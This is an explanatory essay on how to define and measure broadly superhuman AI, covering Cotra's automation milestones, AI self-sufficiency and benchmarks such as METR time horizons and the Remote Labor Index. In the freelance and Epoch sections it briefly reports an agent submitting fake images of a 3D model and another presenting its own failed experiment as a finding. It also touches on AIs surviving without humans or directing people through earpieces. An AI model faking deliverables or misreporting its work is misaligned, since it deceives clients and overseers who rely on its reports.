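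Acting well doesn't always require seeing far ahead. A sailor can cross an ocean without a month-long weather forecast by adjusting the sails as the wind changes. Limits on prediction matter most when a decision is hard to reverse and feedback comes late, as with a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear.

Some problems are hard because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no choices, so if the only way to find the best one is to try them all, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods do well in practice. A delivery company, for example, only needs a shorter route than its competitors use, not the shortest possible one. Some supposed limits are also unproven. AI has now produced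 several candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that certain search problems require exponentially growing time in the worst case.

Results also depend on how rivals respond. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working for almost a year when a rumour prompted OpenAI to launch its agents, which produced a proof within days. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to send agents to find it. When AI becomes cheap for everyone, rivals can use it too. If both sides in the merger negotiation use equally good systems, neither gains much over the other.

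Most of these limits apply to humans as well, so they don't prevent an AI from crossing the threshold. A human drug company has to wait two years for results from its heart patients just as an AI does, and the AI outperforms it by choosing a better molecule. The limits do affect how much that lead is worth. Laws are different because they often treat humans and AIs unequally. A doctor can hold a medical licence and a director can sign for a company, but an AI generally needs a human to do these things for it, unless it can manage without any humans.

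### The case that people and institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these limits will dominate. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

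"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Before the editor changes how a bank works, the bank has to buy it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible when the code fails. According to a review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, buying more chips cannot speed up adoption.

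A medical AI tool can do well in tests without leading to good outcomes. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but badly in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses over 250 AI models yet employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists.

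Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, the important question for the future is who holds power, and an AI could be extremely capable without people giving it much power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI.

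Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence helps much in some of the areas people worry about. It is possible to play chess far better than the best human, but elections and wars depend heavily on chance, and trained human forecasters may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. They forecast that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams, at predicting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

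After a year of rapid progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They then ask whether testing itself could become faster, for instance through computer simulation or regulatory reform.

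The argument for slow adoption is strongest for changes that need many people to cooperate. A cure could exist in 2030, for example, and not reach most patients until 2037. The argument is weaker where one organisation can act alone, because a few people or systems can act very fast even while the wider economy adopts AI slowly. OpenAI didn't need any hospital or bank to adopt its model before using it on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a criminal with a capable hacking agent wouldn't wait for industry to retrain its staff.

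### How much more skill can achieve

The strongest reply is that skill can overcome many of these limits. Strategy, persuasion and invention are cognitive tasks too, so a system past the threshold would be better than people at all of them, and at gaining power. In the speed-up formula, such a system would reduce the waiting time as well as the thinking time. If the six years of waiting in the ten-year drug project fell to two, the project would be completed about five times as fast as it is now.

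People have already found ways to get drugs and vaccines to patients sooner. In the 1990s, American regulators began to approve HIV drugs on evidence that they reduced the amount of virus in the blood, so companies no longer had to wait to see how many patients fell ill or died. Scientists had invented a way to measure the virus and persuaded regulators that the measurement was a reliable guide to patients' health. Moderna's backers saved months by paying for large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. A better strategist might find more shortcuts like these, choose countries where approval is faster, or convince investors to fund five trials at once.

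The gap between experts and novices suggests that skill matters a lot. If a novice and an experienced drug developer had the same laboratory, budget and laws, the novice would probably produce nothing, while the expert would have a fair chance of producing a drug. Both have human brains and face the same two-year wait, so the difference comes from knowing which experiments to run, whom to hire and when to give up. If so much depends on differences within the human range, a system well above that range might achieve far more. On this view, power is also less separate from ability, because people can use their ability to gain power. A founder with no money can raise some by being persuasive, then use it to hire people and buy equipment.

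This reply also has weaknesses. Some of the gap between successful people and everyone else comes from luck, family money or reputation, and a lucky founder is easily mistaken for a brilliant one. Even if greater ability helps a lot within the human range, it may not help much beyond it. In tic-tac-toe, getting better soon stops making a difference, while in chess it continues to matter far beyond the level of the world champion. Nobody yet knows which game persuasion and business strategy resemble more, and the answer may differ between them. There is probably more room to improve at finding good drug targets than at predicting the next election.

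theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further and argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI can acquire the full range of human abilities. The blog post points out that companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any job and then train a model on the recordings, including the job of managing other AIs. If that works, AI could take over much of the organisational change that Kapoor and colleagues see as the bottleneck, by rewriting procedures and training staff. But the dispute wouldn't end there. Heart patients would still take two years to show whether a drug had saved them, however many human jobs AI could do.

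### Evidence that would separate the two views

Slow adoption so far does not settle the debate, because both sides expect slow adoption of systems below the threshold. In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *ai is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. If a hospital refuses to let today's models run a ward, the reason may be that hospitals are slow to change or that the models aren't good enough.

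Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about prediction and persuasion is easier to test. Researchers can give AI systems and teams of trained forecasters the same questions, information and deadlines, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. If the AI systems match the best teams and then stop improving, those teams were probably close to the limit of what can be predicted. If the systems' lead keeps growing, the teams were not close to that limit. Persuasion experiments need more care because researchers shouldn't trick volunteers into serious harm, but they can use small sums of money.

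Progress on goals where success is hard to verify would also be informative. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected papers written by leading agents. Scores on paid freelance work are also relevant. A system that could improve a company's strategy as reliably as the Navier–Stokes agents improved their proof would be strong evidence against the view that such work leaves little room for superhuman skill.

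In drug development, the useful measure is how long each stage takes. If AI speeds up discovery alone, promising molecules will pile up waiting for trials that take as long as before. If AI can also ease the bottlenecks after discovery, the trials themselves should get shorter, as it finds earlier signs that a drug works and helps persuade regulators to accept them. Researchers would also need to check whether AI caused the change, because a new law could shorten trials without it. They could compare similar companies that use the same AI system, some only for advice and others to choose experiments and direct the budget. If the second group does no better, human procedures were not holding the AI back.

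## Milestones defined by removing the humans

A more drastic way to test how much an AI system depends on people is to imagine removing them. If everyone working on the heart drug left permanently, the AI might finish the job, slow down greatly or stop. We can also imagine removing the AI and consider how much the people could do without it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, combines the two thought experiments in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). She wanted precise milestones because, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast of how long it will take.

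### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In every major industry so far, removing the humans would cut output to zero. Farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but these would sit idle with nobody to run them. An industry reaches adequacy when machines by themselves can produce something, however slowly or badly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans, although people may still be better at many parts of the work. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the humans left.

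AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A human with a chess engine can hold another engine to a draw by playing whatever their own engine recommends. But the human adds nothing and costs money, so anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use engines alone.

Let Y be what an industry produces on a given budget with both humans and AIs, Y_AI what it produces with AIs alone, and Y_H what it produces with humans alone. Then the conditions are

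- adequacy: Y_AI > 0
- parity: Y_AI > Y_H
- supremacy: Y_AI > Y

As long as AIs add something to what people can do alone, an industry has to meet these conditions in this order. The loss from removing the humans and the loss from removing the machines can add up to more than 100 percent, because humans and machines make each other more productive. Cotra thinks removing the machines from farming would probably eliminate well over 90 percent of the harvest, while removing the farmers would eliminate all of it.

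Suppose a country grows tomatoes in glasshouses and spends the same amount on them every year. Without AI, its growers could produce 60,000 tonnes.

| Year | Humans and AIs (tonnes) | AIs alone (tonnes) | Loss without humans | Loss without AIs | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 100% | 40% | none |
| 2 | 120,000 | 6,000 | 95% | 50% | adequacy |
| 3 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 60% | 70% | parity |
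| 4 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 20% | 80% | parity |
| 5 | 400,000 | 420,000 | −5% (a gain) | 85% | supremacy |

In year two, the AIs can water and pick, but they lose most of the crop to diseases that a grower would have spotted. By year five, the harvest grows by 5 percent if the growers leave, because their wages would pay to grow more tomatoes than their work adds.

Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent, a figure she calls arbitrary. The tomato industry would meet that standard in year four. Redwood Research's essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) uses about 5 percent, which the industry would not meet until year five.

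Parity has its own weakness, since an industry can reach it just because its people get worse at working without AI. If the growers forgot how to run a glasshouse without AI and could produce only 5,000 tonnes, the industry would reach parity in year two, even though the AIs would lose 95 percent of the crop. Redwood Research makes the comparison more definite by asking whether a company would do better to dismiss its humans or go back to the AI of 2020. That still leaves open whether the humans get time to relearn what they have forgotten.

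### The six milestones

Cotra applies the three levels to the two industries she expects to set the pace for all the others, which gives six milestones. One industry is AI research, and the other is AI production, which includes chips, the factories that make them, those factories' suppliers and the power plants that keep everything running.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If teams of agents had to replace every human researcher and engineer, she expected the agents to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She was not certain, because agents could already run for a long time, give instructions to other agents and leave notes for them. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years.

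In the full post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects research adequacy within a couple of years and research parity perhaps a couple of years later. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, which could bring research supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably need far less data to learn new skills, including physical ones such as operating robots or making semiconductors. Cotra thinks reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them.

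According to Redwood Research's essay, Cotra's median forecast was early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. The essay's own medians for similar milestones were early 2031 and late 2034. It warns that such gaps between medians exaggerate how long the second step is likely to take. For example, if two steps happen one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years, the median date for finishing the first is two years away. The median for finishing both, across the nine equally likely combinations, is seven years away. The medians are five years apart, even though the median length of the second step is only two years.

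The April forecasts already look too slow. In November, Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed over the previous year, and that this pointed to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

Production supremacy, the last of the six, comes closest to the threshold. Cotra argues that it would imply supremacy at practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, such as launching an object into space, mining ore or generating energy. The test is whether someone could explain the goal to an alien, who could then judge whether it had happened. She reasons that making chips and power takes an extremely wide range of physical and scientific skills, so AIs that do all of it better without people would have little left to learn from them.

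This is convincing for goals that use similar skills, such as building a bridge. It is less convincing for goals that depend on how people respond, such as winning an election or agreeing a merger, because a chip factory gives little practice at either. Redwood Research's version of production parity explicitly requires AIs to match humans at winning wars too, including strategy, tactics and logistics, so it does not rely on the inference for war.

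### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra had proposed a related milestone, self-sufficiency, in January 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence. A population of AIs, including its chips, power plants, factories and robots, is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra chose this milestone partly because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Self-sufficiency comes well before production supremacy, which requires AIs to do better without people rather than just manage.

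Ability alone is not enough for self-sufficiency. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if companies had left that work to people, there might be no robots at the station when the people died. The AI would then have to build and deliver some before the grid failed. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition. She expects companies to automate AI production almost as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. AI companies could also take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to set the pace, would probably predict a longer delay, so forecasts of this milestone would show a real disagreement.

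Without humans, the AIs would have to keep repairing buildings, machines and power lines to avoid shutting down. They could make the first extra copies of themselves by rewriting their software to run on less hardware. To grow further, they would need to make more chips, which involves mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits on them. They would also need to build new power sources. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra expects all this to require new science.

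In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years and a less than 10 percent chance within 20. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee trace much of this difference to robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so better AI would make them useful. Lee thinks their hands are still far worse than human ones, and that they break too often.

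Repairs matter a great deal once robots have to do them all themselves. Suppose each robot breaks down after seven days of work, and fixing it takes two days of another robot's time. The robots would then spend two-sevenths of their working time, about 29 percent, on repairing one another. If each repair took eight days, they could not keep themselves running, however many there were.

Lee also expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. These workers would be scattered around the world because some work, such as running a mine in Chile, needs somebody on site. Much essential knowledge also exists only in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies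 will have trained AIs on many of these tasks because doing so is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could work out the others by trial and error. AIs might also do without large robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Lee and Cotra both accept that weaker milestones would come earlier. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Cotra suggests tracking how many humans the AI population needs. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions, and would like researchers to map the whole production chain to see how the number changes. This count could show progress for years before anyone could say that AI had become self-sufficient. Cotra expects a long period near the end when nobody knows whether AIs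 could replace the few people still involved.

### Coders, researchers and experts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model that is now a common reference point, also defines several milestones by removing people. These milestones start with software and widen to all cognitive work.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Using 5% of an AI company's computing power, AIs alone write code as productively as its human coders would without AI. |
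| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The AI is also an automated coder. Using 1% of the computing power, it chooses experiments and learns from them as well as a staff in which everyone matched the company's best researcher. |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AIs could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. |
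| ASI | AIs could do the same share of jobs, with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional. |

Later versions define the first two milestones by whether a company would choose AI over human workers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described an automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described SAR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. They expected SAR in 2027.

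In Cotra's terms, an automated coder has reached parity in coding, and SAR is a harder form of parity because the AIs are compared with the strongest possible human team. Neither test requires supremacy, since a company could prefer AIs alone to humans alone and still do best with both, as the tomato growers do in year three. According to the 2025 description, SAR would make all human researchers obsolete, but the test doesn't require that.

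TED-AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and reaching it doesn't require removing any humans. The 95 percent test is a way to make that definition precise. The AIs don't have to be able to do all the jobs at once, but they must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. The test depends only on what AIs could do, so companies might reach TED-AI and leave every office worker in place. Redwood Research suspects the test is weaker than its designers intended, and adds the requirement that the AI beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely. TED-AI only has to match the best experts, so it could arrive slightly before the threshold.

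The standard for ASI depends on how one measures a lead in skill. If the median dealmaker scored 100 and the best scored 130, an ASI would have to score 190. For a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, the AI Futures Project measures the lead in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people vary. If the best researcher were three standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to be nine above it. On a normal curve, only about one person in 10 billion billion would be that good, so nobody could check the figure by testing people.

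Genewein and colleagues considered, but did not adopt, a definition of ASI under which human help no longer improves the results. This is close to Cotra's supremacy, which goes slightly further by requiring that humans be a net hindrance. Genewein and colleagues call their version "human obsolescence" and set it aside partly because the name is easily misunderstood. People would still be needed to direct an ASI towards results they find worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to its thinking.

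### Problems with the removal test

Cotra points out that AIs may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. In year two of the tomato example, the country would lose 95 percent of its harvest if it removed the humans to test the AIs. A company could run a smaller test, such as giving agents a copy of its code and a fixed amount of computing power and leaving them alone for three months. If they made a real advance, that would be good evidence of adequacy in research, though they would still depend on people for chips and electricity.

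The result depends on how long the test lasts. A hydroelectric dam can generate power for some time after its staff leave, so it could pass a one-day test but fail a one-year test. A test that removes people overnight may also fail AIs that could cope after a few months of rebuilding. Redwood Research therefore allows a brief period to repurpose robots and factories, but no further progress in AI.

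Firms also keep people for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose AIs could run a pharmacy better than any human, but the law required a pharmacist to approve each prescription. If the pharmacists left, all legal sales would stop, and the pharmacy would appear to fall short even of adequacy. Anyone using the test has to say whether the legal requirement is removed along with the people. Staff numbers can mislead for the same reason, since a company may employ hundreds of people it doesn't need.

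Needing fewer humans is also different from being better at the goal. Automatic lifts replaced lift operators with a row of buttons, which didn't require machines to be smarter than the operators. A news site might publish more articles per dollar after dismissing its journalists, but this would count as supremacy only if output were measured by the number of articles, regardless of whether they were true. An AI can also be better at the goal while still needing humans. The AI that directs people through earpieces might plan better than any government, yet production would collapse if the people left. Such an AI could have crossed the threshold while AI production was still below adequacy.

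### OpenAI's charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" suggests that the systems need little human help, but the definition is based on how much work AI does better than humans, while adequacy depends on whether any essential work still needs humans. Suppose making a chip takes ten equally valuable steps, and AIs outperform humans at nine but cannot do the tenth. They are better at 90 percent of the work, yet production would stop without humans. If they could do all ten steps, but badly, they would reach adequacy without outperforming anyone.

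The charter also leaves open what counts as work. When one commentator suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, more or less met OpenAI's definition, Cotra objected that it couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit. Tests of separate tasks can miss such failures. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects remained small. Removing the people from a whole business would also test the work that connects the tasks, such as noticing that a supplier has stopped answering.

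OpenAI now puts less weight on a single point of arrival. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that the company's new principles call on society to deal with "each successive level of AI capability". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives people a long-term role in deciding what is worth doing. That role is compatible with supremacy, because a country could run its glasshouses without human growers while people still decided whether to grow tomatoes.

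## What current tests show

Nobody has yet tested whether AI could run a whole industry without people, so the evidence about the threshold comes from smaller tests. Some measure breadth by giving a system many different tasks, or tasks unlike any it has encountered before. Others measure how well it pursues a goal through work that would take a person hours or weeks.

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

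*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system that matched a well-educated adult in all of them would score 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
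| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, the ability to learn something at work on Monday and still know it the following week. The zero is hard to see in the total because the total is an arithmetic mean. With a geometric mean, harmonic mean or minimum, that one zero would make the total zero.

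These scores are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. A good student and a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem would both get 10 for mathematics. A system that scored 100 would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but the scale cannot show whether it outperforms humans, as the threshold for broadly superhuman AI requires.

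### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of how efficiently AI learns, uses a set of unfamiliar games called ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid and a few possible actions, with no instructions or stated goal. It has to work out the rules by trying things, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize set the human baseline. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A system loses points if it needs more actions than that, so it cannot get a high score just by trying everything. Since players who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline, the standard is higher than a typical person's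 performance. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent when ARC Prize launched the test earlier in 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects a model to a task) and 99.9 percent with another.

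ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. A second harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress the record of a long game. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

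The harness affected Astra's scores more than the reasoning effort did. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent across six reasoning effort settings, and did better with no extended reasoning than with a little. In OpenAI's harness, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company turned on the same two features.

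ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should pass using the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher score is more relevant to the threshold, because anyone who uses an AI to pursue a goal will give it the best software available. ARC Prize does not treat either score as proof of AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect, whereas customers and regulators may respond differently to the same action.

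### The claims that AGI had arrived

After OpenAI released Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "the AGI era" was beginning and that he personally thought "we're there". Neither named a definition or a test. The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, therefore published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

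The society found no generally accepted test to apply. For some of the best-known proposals, it had no results for Astra, only evidence from earlier GPT models. These included Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The society also considered a list of ten difficult tasks by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They would take success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality.

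OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model, and Astra only translated and checked it. Crediting Astra with the proof therefore combines the abilities of different systems. Combining them would be reasonable if the systems worked together, since a collection of specialists could cross the threshold, but the claim should then name the collection.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs. Even so, Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gap is harder to describe than it used to be because simple errors and invented facts no longer account for most of it.

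### The time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI performance on long tasks is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four-step method.

1. People with relevant expertise attempt each task, most of which involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
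2. AI agents attempt the same tasks.
3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at every task length.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve passes through one half.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that the 80 percent horizon is roughly a quarter of the 50 percent one. That corresponds to k = 1, which gives these figures for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours:

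| Length of task for a human | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% |

So an agent that succeeds at half of week-long tasks may be reliable enough to leave unsupervised only on tasks shorter than half an hour. The first row is a rough extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, which a few faulty tasks would distort.

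*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best public models, such as GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about forty hours, or one working week, and that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks.

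Progress has been faster than Cotra expected. In January, when the record was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours.

The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many of METR's tasks that too few hard ones remained to show its limit. According to METR (2026), most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. An expanded set from January included 31 longer tasks, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate how long the rest would take. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most when the paper was published, so one or two extra successes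 could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual experts differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every recalculation. The pace of improvement is therefore better established than the length of the horizons, although the check could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might also affect the pace.

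Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

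### From test tasks to office tasks

Horizons look much shorter when the tasks come from people's actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best models succeed about as often on work that would take a person a full week.

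In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam finds time horizons 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's method would suggest for the same models. OpenAI's horizon is roughly 12 minutes.

Part of this difference may arise because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Employees also sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If 15 percent of their requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On the curve above, that alone would shorten its 80 percent horizon to a quarter of its length. The remaining gap at OpenAI would still be large, at about eight times.

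### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete jobs that clients once paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis, and are worth over $144,000 in total, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

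| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to this standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest figure, along with about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the full set, 41.3 percent would be 99 projects.

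Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend up to $50. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. If the 22 missing projects were counted as failures, its score would be 14.6 percent.

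The researchers also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI. The AI reviewers ranked the models in roughly the right order but rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high. On one job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which reviewers could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape.

In these projects, unlike in software, longer jobs are not reliably harder for an AI. An agent might complete a 30-hour data analysis and fail at a three-hour animation, so a single time horizon would poorly summarize its ability to do freelance work. The index also sets a lower standard than the threshold, because the agent only has to match one competent professional. The agent still fails to do so on more than half of the projects.

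### Research, design and judgement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's everyday work. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's work, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the model met every item on the grading list.

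*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the items in its evaluation on average. It warns that this doesn't mean the models were 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easiest items first. Every piece of work in the evaluation still needed correction or would have been rejected. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style. But Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the evaluation, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff had begun to automate it.

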